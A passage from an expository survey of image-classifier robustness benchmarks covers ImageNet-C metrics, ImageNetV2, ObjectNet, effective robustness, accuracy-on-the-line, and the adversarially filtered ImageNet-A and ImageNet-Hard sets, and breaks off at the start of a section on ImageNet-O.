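A falling mCE doesn't necessarily mean that networks cope better with damage, since a network that makes fewer errors on every picture will also make fewer on damaged ones. Suppose a network's error rate is 24 percent on unaltered pictures and averages 50 percent in fog, while AlexNet's rates are 44 and 70 percent. The network's corruption error for fog is 50/70, or 71 percent, yet fog costs both networks 26 points. The relative corruption error captures this by subtracting each network's ordinary error rate first:

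Relative CE_c(f) = Σ_s [E_{s,c}(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σ_s [E_{s,c}(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)].

In the fog example, the relative measure is 100 percent. For real networks, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet and had, if anything, become slightly worse. Better networks made fewer errors on damaged pictures mainly because they made fewer errors on all pictures.

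Later papers don't always use the same measure. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for instance, reports accuracy averaged over 19 corruptions, without dividing by AlexNet's errors. A score on ImageNet-C is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the paper computed it.

### ImageNetV2

By 2019, researchers had been comparing networks on the same ImageNet validation pictures for years and often chose designs and settings by those scores, so part of the apparent progress could have been adaptation to that set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original collection procedure. They took candidate pictures uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as ImageNet's and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48 with the original instructions. The main version of the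 resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures, ten per class.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports that every network tested was 11 to 14 points less accurate on ImageNetV2, a new test set, than on the original. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent and AlexNet's from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because a test set of 10,000 pictures measures accuracy to within about one point.

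Adaptation to the old pictures doesn't explain them well either. If recent networks owed their scores to it, they should have lost the most on new pictures. Instead the ranking hardly changed, and the accuracies fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The slope of new accuracy against old accuracy is above 1, so each percentage point gained on the old pictures came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation to the old pictures could still have reduced all the networks' accuracy on the new ones by a similar amount.

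They suspected instead that the new pictures were slightly harder. They had recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that the picture showed the class. They built three versions of the test set from the same candidates, with different selection frequencies, and removed mislabelled pictures by hand.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
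|---|---|---|
| Original validation pictures | 0.71 | |
| Matched to the original (main version) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Choosing different correctly labelled pictures thus changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the range between the weakest and strongest networks since AlexNet. But the main version should have been as easy as the original, because its selection frequencies matched the original's.

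In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed why the selection frequencies of ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 didn't truly match. About ten workers judged each picture, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The unfiltered Flickr pool contained many pictures whose labels were doubtful, and some of these got high frequencies by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads every time, the two piles look identical until someone flips them again.

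They repeated the measurement with 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original pictures and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were less clear after all. They then estimated how large the accuracy drop would be if the two sets had the same true selection frequencies.

| Method | Estimated drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original comparison | 11.7 points |
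| New measurements, no correction for noise | 5.7 points |
| Standard statistical correction (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| Explicit model of the noise | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

On the last estimate, the mismatch accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. Other differences between the sets, or adaptation to the old one, could explain the rest. This supports the suspicion of Recht and colleagues that the new pictures were harder. It also means that most of the drop is weak evidence of how networks handle new photographs as clear as the old ones. The networks are still sensitive to small differences in difficulty that may not affect people. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets.

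### ObjectNet

Test images collected by repeating a web search still reflect the habits of the people who post photographs. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided this by paying people to take new pictures in their homes. A phone app named an object, without showing an example, and specified one of four kinds of room, one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles. An animated box on the screen showed the required pose. The app chose these settings at random, so a chair was no more likely to stand upright in a living room than to lie on its side in a bathroom.

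Nearly 6,000 workers submitted 95,824 pictures for ObjectNet, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of them, in 313 classes. They removed almost a quarter of the submissions because the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms of use forbid training on the pictures.

Of the 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's. On these, six well-known networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the ImageNet pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29 percent right. In a preliminary test, seven people named about 95 percent of the objects correctly.

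Barbu and colleagues measured the effect of each factor by comparing the best and worst settings within each class and averaging the differences. The gap was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These figures probably overstate the effects, because choosing the best and worst settings separately for each class includes random variation in the gap. With about 40 pictures per class in each kind of room, chance alone could produce a gap of around 10 points.

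*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that cropping the pictures to the object raised accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with running the same code on whole pictures. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27 to 70 percent. Cropping also enlarges the object and removes other objects, so the background may not account for the whole gain. Even with cropping, the networks did much worse than on ImageNet.

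ObjectNet can't remove every correlation. It contains only household objects that a person can safely move, some classes come mostly in one colour, and workers were more likely to hold some objects than others.

### ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R

Two further test sets replace photographs with pictures in other styles. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 sketches of all 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, such as paintings and sculptures, according to the dataset list in *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Like the repainted pictures in the texture experiments, both lack much of the natural texture that networks can use in photographs. But people made these images, so the shapes can change too, and a cartoon dog may only roughly have a dog's outline.

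Accuracy on ImageNet-R was low at first. Among the networks that Taori and colleagues tested, the best one trained without extra data classified 57.8 percent of the images correctly. Its training included adversarial examples.

### Effective and relative robustness

A higher score on any of these sets can come from a better classifier in general or from one that handles the shift better. Taori and colleagues separated the two by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They first used 78 ordinary models, trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness, to find what shifted accuracy to expect at each level of ordinary accuracy. This baseline, β(x), is a straight line after both accuracies are converted to log-odds:

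ln[β(x) / (1 − β(x))] = w · ln[x / (1 − x)] + v.

Here x is accuracy on the ordinary test set, and w and v are constants fitted separately for each shifted set. The linear fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 and close for ObjectNet, but it failed for ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

*Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy that the baseline predicts from its ordinary accuracy. For example, if the baseline predicts 63 percent on the shifted set for a hypothetical model with 76 percent ordinary accuracy, and the model scores 68 percent, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points.

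*Relative robustness* is the change in shifted accuracy that a training method causes. If the invented model were a modified version of a network that scored 82 percent on ordinary pictures and 70 percent on shifted ones, its relative robustness would be −2 points. The modified model loses less accuracy under the shift than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, but the original is the better choice for classifying shifted pictures.

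This happened with adversarially robust models in a video test that scored each model on the frame it handled worst among near-identical neighbours. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 networks among them averaged −8.5 points.

On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, most methods proposed to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness. The main exceptions were some models trained on much larger datasets, and even their gains were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above the baseline, while one trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection scored 0.23 points below it. CLIP, a later model trained on captioned web pictures, scored much further above the baseline.

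Taori and colleagues also tested whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. These correlations may be low partly because few of the models had any effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but results on the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. Some corruptions, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors than others, but training on them didn't produce substantial robustness to newly collected datasets.

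ImageNet-R is a partial exception. Combining two methods that distort the training pictures gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on it, and one adversarially trained model had 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness. Artificial changes to the training pictures may therefore help when the test pictures differ in style, even if they help little on a new set of ordinary photographs.

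### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern far beyond ImageNet in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from deep networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that a straight line accounts for.

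| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, accuracy in the worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Adjusting a model's hyperparameters, training it for longer or adding training images from the same distribution changed its accuracy on both the original and the shifted test sets, but the model stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies.

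The lines are straight only after a transformation. A line through plain accuracies must go wrong near the ends, and the one that Recht and colleagues fitted gives a perfect classifier 90.8 percent on ImageNetV2 and a very poor one less than zero. Miller and colleagues therefore use the *probit*, Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 50 percent has a probit of 0, and accuracies near 0 or 100 percent have very large negative or positive probits. In a later fit to 50 models, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found for ImageNetV2

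Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.946 × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − 0.309.

For old accuracies of 50, 76 and 90 percent, this gives new accuracies of about 38, 64 and 82 percent. The drop is about 12 points for the two lower accuracies and 8 points for the highest.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which such lines appear. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each picture is a list of d numbers, x, drawn from a bell curve centred on y·μ with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x. It is right with probability Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), so the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ / σ‖θ‖. In the new setting, the centre moves to y·(aμ + bΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes cσ. Substituting these gives

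Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (b/cσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first term is a line with slope a/c, which is the same for every classifier. The other term is an error that differs between classifiers. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and all the classifiers lie close to the line.

The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. A test set that swaps the backgrounds of cows and camels breaks this condition, because it moves the pictures in the direction that a classifier relying on the ground is sensitive to. The setting is also too simple to reproduce the ImageNetV2 line, which doesn't pass through zero.

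### When the relation weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, models with 95 percent accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50 percent (chance) and 95 percent at a new one. Dividing the familiar pictures in a camera-trap dataset differently also made the relation between accuracy on familiar and new data less regular.

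The fit may be poor under Gaussian noise because the noise violates an assumption of the mathematical derivation, that the shift scales the spread of the data equally in every direction. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures vary together, but this noise changes each pixel independently, so it also changes the shape of the spread. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same pattern of variation as the pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

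Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining some wrong training labels, a model that memorises them, and data with many irrelevant features or a misleading one that is easy to learn. In one experiment, a network sorted handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest, and colour partly predicted the label. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link to colour. With few wrong training labels, ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together, but with many they moved in opposite directions.

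They also trained more than 400 models on satellite images, where the region partly predicted the label. With 50 percent label noise, the models that memorised the wrong labels showed the same reversal. The reversal disappeared without label noise, and also when early stopping, smaller networks or stronger penalties kept the models from memorising all the wrong labels.

To fit a wrongly labelled picture, a model has to find something that sets it apart from correctly labelled pictures of the same object, and an irrelevant detail will do. Each such detail may have little effect on familiar data, but a shift that changes many of them can overwhelm the useful features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses n irrelevant features, with weights between m and M in size, and the shift changes these features independently with spread s. For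 an example on the positive side of the decision boundary, the probability that the shift pushes it to the other side is at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

Γ = n (mg − C/n)² / (2s²M²).

Here g measures how strongly the average shift pushes against the weights, and C is the highest score the classifier gives any example before the shift. The result applies when C is at most nmg, so the combined push can outweigh even that score. The bound then grows with the number of irrelevant features. In the simulations, more training data made matters worse, because at a fixed rate of wrong labels, a larger training set contains more of them to memorise.

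These conditions are hard to meet, and datasets rarely have half their labels wrong. ImageNet also has wrong labels, yet accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises steadily with accuracy on ImageNet. The reversal is mainly a concern for datasets with very noisy labels and a strong shortcut.

### Predicting accuracy without new labels

Someone who wants to use a classifier in a new setting often has plenty of pictures from it but no labels. Baek and colleagues found that accuracy can be estimated from the agreement between networks, which can be measured without labels. Agreement is the share of pictures to which two networks give the same label, right or wrong. When networks' accuracy on new pictures is linearly related to their accuracy on familiar ones, agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line.

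For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274 on the probit scale. It predicts that a network with 76 percent ordinary accuracy will have 66 percent accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the line fitted to actual accuracies gives 64. On the datasets where the relation holds, the method's average error was at most 2 points. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line, so a user can check agreement first to decide whether to trust the prediction. The match between the two lines seems to occur only in neural networks, and nobody has fully explained it.

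In 2025, Yu and colleagues tested ten prediction methods, including agreement, on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods ranked models well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier papers had mostly tested such methods on corruptions, so they probably overstated how reliable the methods are.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to rank models without using any pictures from the new setting. They feed a network pairs of ordinary ImageNet pictures and measure how far apart its output probabilities are. The score is

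1 − (average squared distance for same-class pairs) / (average squared distance for different-class pairs).

A network scores close to 1 if it gives similar outputs for pictures of the same class and very different outputs for pictures of different classes. Among 27 ImageNet models, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.984 with the ranking by accuracy on ObjectNet, and at least 0.905 with the rankings by accuracy on four other sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. Much of this could be because better classifiers do better on all of these sets. After controlling for ordinary accuracy, the correlation was still about 0.94 on ObjectNet but fell to 0.66 on ImageNet-C.

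The score predicts the order of the models but not how accurate each will be. It was also less reliable in medicine. For 44 chest X-ray models, the correlation was about 0.85 on three outside datasets but 0.31 on a fourth, which covered only pneumonia. Using only the models' pneumonia outputs raised that last correlation to 0.66.

A method that doesn't use the new pictures must also give the same ranking for every new setting. In the cow and camel example, the rule based on the ground does better than the rule based on shape on the usual backgrounds but far worse when the backgrounds are swapped, so no single ranking can be right for both settings.

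## ImageNet-A, a test set of photographs that fooled a classifier

ImageNet-A is built from a classifier's errors, whereas tests that use fog, sketches or chairs lying on their sides measure how much accuracy drops under changes chosen in advance. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs of ImageNet classes and kept only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong, a method they call adversarial filtration. They call the pictures natural adversarial examples because they fool the network without having been altered.

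The filter was meant to remove pictures that a network can classify correctly using a misleading cue, such as a cow that it recognises by the pasture. But it removes every picture the network classifies correctly, including a cow that it recognises by shape.

### How the filter works

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, like calling a Persian cat a candle, and not a minor one, like calling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier. They avoided classes whose appearance had changed since 2012 (such as "iPod"), vague classes ("spiral"), common backdrops ("valley"), and groups of classes that tend to overlap ("eraser", "pencil sharpener" and "pencil case").

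The candidate photographs came from the photo site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, where users upload and name pictures of animals. ImageNet's own test set was too small to use, because filtering would have left some classes with no pictures.

1. Two ResNet-50s classified ten crops of each photograph. One had received extra training on the 200 classes, and the other used only the 200 relevant logits out of its 1,000.
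2. The researchers deleted the photograph if the networks got any crop right, or if either gave the true class a probability above 15 percent.
3. They allowed each confusion to appear at most 15 times in the shortlist. Otherwise a few common ones, such as Persian cat and lynx, would have taken up much of the set.
4. Graduate students who had memorised the class list picked clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

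The counts for dragonflies show how selective this was.

| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| After the two ResNet-50s | 8,925 |
| After the limit on repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| After the choice by hand | 80 |

Filtering with the networks alone removed 89 percent of the dragonfly photographs, and fewer than one in a thousand reached the test set. A network could therefore fail on every dragonfly photograph in ImageNet-A and still recognise most of those on iNaturalist. Accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't estimate accuracy on any natural collection of photographs.

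The finished set has 7,500 pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would label about 90 percent of them correctly. Ordinary networks usually reach at least 90 percent accuracy on ImageNet's own pictures of the same 200 classes.

Selecting the pictures by hand matters because filtering concentrates wrong labels. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 candidates have the wrong label, and a network misclassifies 10 percent of the correctly labelled ones. The filter keeps those 990 misclassified pictures, but it also keeps nearly all of the 100 mislabelled ones, because when the network recognises the object, its prediction differs from the wrong label. The share of wrong labels rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

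ImageNet-A contains some faulty pictures. For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had ten volunteers check the whole set. They removed 127 pictures, or 1.7 percent, that showed several kinds of object or that the volunteers couldn't recognise even when they knew the label. One picture labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and another labelled "cucumber" showed eyeshades.

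### Early results

The 2021 version of the paper reports results for about thirty networks. A random guess among 200 classes would be right 0.5 percent of the time.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| ResNet-50, retrained from scratch | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
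| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNet-152 with Res2Net blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

The ResNet-50s used as the filter score essentially zero because the photographs were chosen to fool them. Another ResNet-50, trained from a new random start, got only 2.17 percent. The mistakes must come mainly from the network's design and training data, because the filtering networks' particular weights account for only about two points.

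Changing the training pictures helped little. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, did best among these methods, while training on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of paintings raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on 80 percent of ImageNet-A, but it still got less than 2 percent of the remaining pictures right, so the set doesn't seem to contain a simple shortcut that a network could learn from 6,000 examples.

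Different designs brought larger gains. Replacing ResNet-50's building blocks with redesigned ones, called Res2Net blocks, raised its accuracy from 2.17 to 14.59 percent. The small version of DeiT, a vision transformer (a type of network that doesn't use convolutions), scored 19 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for a Res2Net of similar size. Part of this lead could come from DeiT's training, which included Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training pictures. Mixup raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better designs were more promising than more data, because ten times as many labelled pictures had added only 9 points. Results from much larger training sets later weakened this conclusion.

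### The mistakes they saw

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several common types of mistake. They didn't count how often each type occurred, so the paper doesn't show which is the most frequent.

Networks applied some labels too broadly, labelling metal objects as sundials, thin radiating lines as harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders), and circles as tricycles. They also relied heavily on colour and texture. A network confidently labelled one picture "banana", but labelled it correctly after the researchers changed its colours.

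Backgrounds also misled the networks, which associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, their predictions switched between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

ImageNet-A can reveal some harmful spurious features, such as a feeder that the network associates with hummingbirds. The set could include a photograph of a squirrel raiding a feeder if the network classified it as a hummingbird, but not a photograph of the feeder alone, because every picture must show one of the 200 classes. The overall score also combines errors caused by spurious features with errors of every other type.

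### What a filtered score measures

Suppose two networks each classify 90 percent of 10,000 photographs correctly, and someone keeps only the 1,000 that the first network got wrong. If the second network's errors are independent of the first's, it gets 900 of the 1,000 right and scores 90 percent. If the two networks fail on exactly the same photographs, it scores zero. The networks are equally accurate, so the difference comes entirely from how much their errors overlap. In general,

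filtered score = 1 − P(both networks wrong) / P(first network wrong).

Errors can overlap because some photographs are harder than others. Suppose both networks always get 8,000 easy photographs right, and each gets a random half of the other 2,000 right. Both networks are still 90 percent accurate. The filter leaves 1,000 hard photographs, and the second network gets 500 of them right.

It would also score 50 percent if all the photographs were equally hard but the networks shared half of their errors. A low score therefore reflects a mixture of the photographs' difficulty and the network's resemblance to the one that did the filtering, and the score alone can't separate the two.

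At first, classifiers' errors on ImageNet-A overlapped almost completely. AlexNet gets 56.5 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, so it should have scored above half if the errors were independent, but it scored 1.77 percent. The strict filter probably contributed, because a picture that two networks misclassify on all ten crops is likely to be misclassified by others.

In the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021), one of the dataset's creators, says that filtered pictures "transfer" to another network if it does not do significantly better on them than the network used for filtering. By this definition, the pictures clearly transfer to AlexNet but only partly to DeiT-base, which got more than a quarter of them right.

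### The bend at ResNet-50's accuracy

Overlapping errors also affect how quickly scores rise. Suppose each better network corrects some of a weaker network's errors and makes no new ones. If the filtering network has an error rate of e₀ and another network has an error rate of e, the other network scores

1 − e/e₀ if e is below e₀, and 0 otherwise.

If the filter is 90 percent accurate, a network with 95 percent accuracy would score 50 percent on the filtered set. Each point of ordinary accuracy above 90 would add 10 points, and every network at or below 90 would score zero.

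Real networks came close to this pattern. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures scored near chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ordinary pictures of the same classes came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Because a single straight line can't fit this change in slope, they fitted two that meet at ResNet-50.

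For this reason they treat ImageNet-A separately from newly collected sets such as ImageNetV2. Early networks lose far more accuracy on ImageNet-A than on those sets, but later networks recover it more quickly. A 16-point gain on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect only 2 points of ordinary progress, with no special gain in robustness.

Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for the models that existed at the time. They cite Swag, a filtered language test of common sense. When it was released, the best model scored 59 percent and a human expert 85 percent. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86 percent.

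### Busy backgrounds and small objects

A simpler explanation for the low scores is that the objects in ImageNet-A are hard to find. Li and colleagues compared its photographs of stingrays and red foxes with ImageNet's and found that the animals in ImageNet-A often filled less of the picture and had more clutter around them. Some of the stingrays lay on a shore instead of swimming.

They also made heat maps for 100 randomly chosen pictures to show which regions contributed most to a network's prediction. In about 70 percent of the pictures that the network got wrong, the highlighted region didn't overlap the object.

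To test the effect directly, the researchers had volunteers draw a box around the object in each picture, then gave networks only the contents of the box.

| Network | Whole picture | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

AdvProp trains on adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures. It raised EfficientNet-B7's score on whole pictures by more than 6 points, although standard adversarial training had slightly lowered ResNet-50's.

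To separate the effect of removing the background from that of enlarging the object, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 smaller crops in which the object stayed about as large as before. Its accuracy on these crops was 16.9 percent. They attribute those 17 points mainly to the missing background and the other 8 to the larger object.

These figures probably overstate both effects. After the filtering, ResNet-50's score started at zero, so any change to the pictures could only raise it. EfficientNet-B7 gives a fairer estimate because it was not used in the filtering and started at 38 percent. Cropping still raised its score by 11 points.

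Networks also improve without being shown where the object is. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) enlarged each picture and kept only the centre. This alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09 to 14.58 percent.

They then tried a range of zoom levels at each of nine positions in the picture, counting a picture as solved at that position if any level gave the right answer. The centre beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and about 23 on ObjectNet, but by only 1 to 5 points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A network could therefore score higher on ImageNet-A by concentrating on the middle of the picture, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

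Taesiri and colleagues also counted an image as solved if ResNet-50 classified at least one of many zoomed versions correctly. With the 36 most useful zoom settings, it solved 55.7 percent of ImageNet-A, well above the 18 percent expected from guessing 36 different classes out of 200. With all 324 settings it solved 66.7 percent, but this figure is harder to interpret because 324 guesses are enough to name all 200 classes.

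ResNet-50 still fails on some ImageNet-A pictures after they are cropped to frame the object better. Li and colleagues built a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus, by discarding pictures with very small objects and cropping the rest until each object filled about as much of the frame as it usually does in ImageNet. They also discarded any picture whose crop ResNet-50 could recognise, which left 3,286 pictures.

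Two people scored 79.5 and 76.7 percent on 600 of the new pictures, while the best network, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, scored 49.6 percent on the full set. Two other people trained for the test but dropped out because they couldn't reach 90 percent on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The comparison favours people somewhat, since the filter kept only pictures that people could classify and a network couldn't. It still suggests that unusual shapes, poses and lighting cause many errors even when the object is easy to find.

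### ImageNet-Hard, filtered on a different network

Taesiri and colleagues used zooming to build a new filtered set, with CLIP in place of ResNet-50. They started with pictures from ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, plus corrupted ImageNet pictures, and kept only those for which CLIP misclassified all 324 zoomed versions.

This gave 13,925 pictures. The researchers removed 2,945 because the picture was unusable, the label was doubtful, or the class was nearly identical to another, such as "tub" and "bathtub". The final set, ImageNet-Hard, has 10,980 pictures. The researchers estimate that 14.7 percent of its labels are still unreliable.

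The same networks rank very differently on the two filtered sets.

| Network | ImageNet-A (filtered on ResNet-50) | ImageNet-Hard (filtered on CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.3% | 1.9% |

CLIP is far ahead on ImageNet-A but far behind on ImageNet-Hard, where even AlexNet beats it. ImageNet-Hard contains only pictures that CLIP fails on, just as ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50 fails on, so this result doesn't show that AlexNet is better at classifying difficult photographs.

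The effect extends to models related to CLIP. A version of CLIP that takes larger images scored 2.0 percent, and none of 68 OpenCLIP models reached 16 percent.

The highest score was 39.0 percent, for EfficientNet-L2, which gets 88.4 percent on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It takes pictures 800 pixels wide, and networks that take larger pictures generally did better. Taesiri and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to compare the predicted and correct labels for EfficientNet-L2's errors. About 39 percent were confusions between related things, such as a bucket and a barrel, and the rest were between unrelated things, such as a cloak and a jigsaw puzzle. GPT-3.5 was given only the names, so this comparison could not detect wrong labels.

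### From 2 percent to the human range

Other models available in 2021 scored higher than DeiT-base's 28.2 percent. Noisy Student, a large EfficientNet-L2, scored 83.7 percent in 2020, according to Li and colleagues. Taori and colleagues report that it was trained on 300 million extra pictures from a Google collection. CLIP, which scored 71.3 percent, was also trained on a very large number of web pictures. Li and colleagues warn that such collections may have similar origins to ImageNet-A, whose pictures also come from the web, so some of the gain could come from test pictures that leaked into the training data.

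By 2022 the best networks lost little accuracy on the shifted test sets as a group. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, trained several versions of a large network with different settings and averaged their weights. The resulting network scored 90.94 percent on ImageNet and an average of 85.02 percent on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The best single version averaged 84.68 percent on those five sets, so most of this performance came from the underlying network and its huge training set rather than from averaging the weights.

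ImageNet-A remains hard for networks of ordinary size trained on ImageNet's labels. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) reports scores of roughly 15 to 25 percent for four such networks, including newer designs than any in the 2021 paper.

They also tried to correct the networks' reliance on backgrounds. A language model listed visible parts for each class, such as a bird's wings and beak, and an image tool located those parts in 1,500 training pictures. They then trained the networks further, rewarding them for basing predictions on these regions and penalising them for using the rest of the picture.

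This method raised one vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 16.1 to about 26 percent. Using the outline of the whole object instead gave 24.1 percent. Only half of ImageNet's classes appeared in the 1,500 pictures, but on average the other half gained just as much, about 8 points compared with 7, so the network had apparently learned something general about which parts of an image to use. It still got about three quarters of ImageNet-A wrong, so either reliance on backgrounds is at most part of the problem, or this method removes only part of that reliance.

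A network that scores close to 90 percent, the estimated human accuracy, avoids most of ResNet-50's errors on these 200 classes. It may make other errors, as CLIP does on ImageNet-Hard, and small differences between networks at this level mean little because some of the labels are wrong. A high score also doesn't show which cues led to the right answers. If a web-scale training set contains many photographs of stingrays on beaches, a network can learn to treat sand as evidence for "stingray", which would raise its score on ImageNet-A's stranded stingrays.

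## ImageNet-O and the detection of unfamiliar objects

Every picture in ImageNet-A shows a class that the classifier was trained on, so a correct label always exists. In use, a classifier is also given pictures of objects that belong to none of its classes. ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus rex, so a network trained on it can only give a picture of a T. rex a wrong label. An OOD detector should flag such pictures so that the classifier can leave them without a label. ImageNet-O, which Hendrycks and colleagues released with ImageNet-A, tests how well detectors do this.

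The usual baseline classes a picture as familiar if the classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) for it is above a cut-off. This works if the classifier is less confident about unfamiliar objects than about familiar ones. Take the earlier example of a network whose only classes are cow, sheep and camel, with one feature for grass and one for the outline of a large four-legged animal.

| Picture | Is the class known? | Network's answer | MSP |
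|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | 84.4% |
| Horse on grass | No | Cow | 84.4% |
| Cow on sand | Yes | Camel | 70.5% |
| Grass, no animal | No | Cow or sheep | 49.5% |

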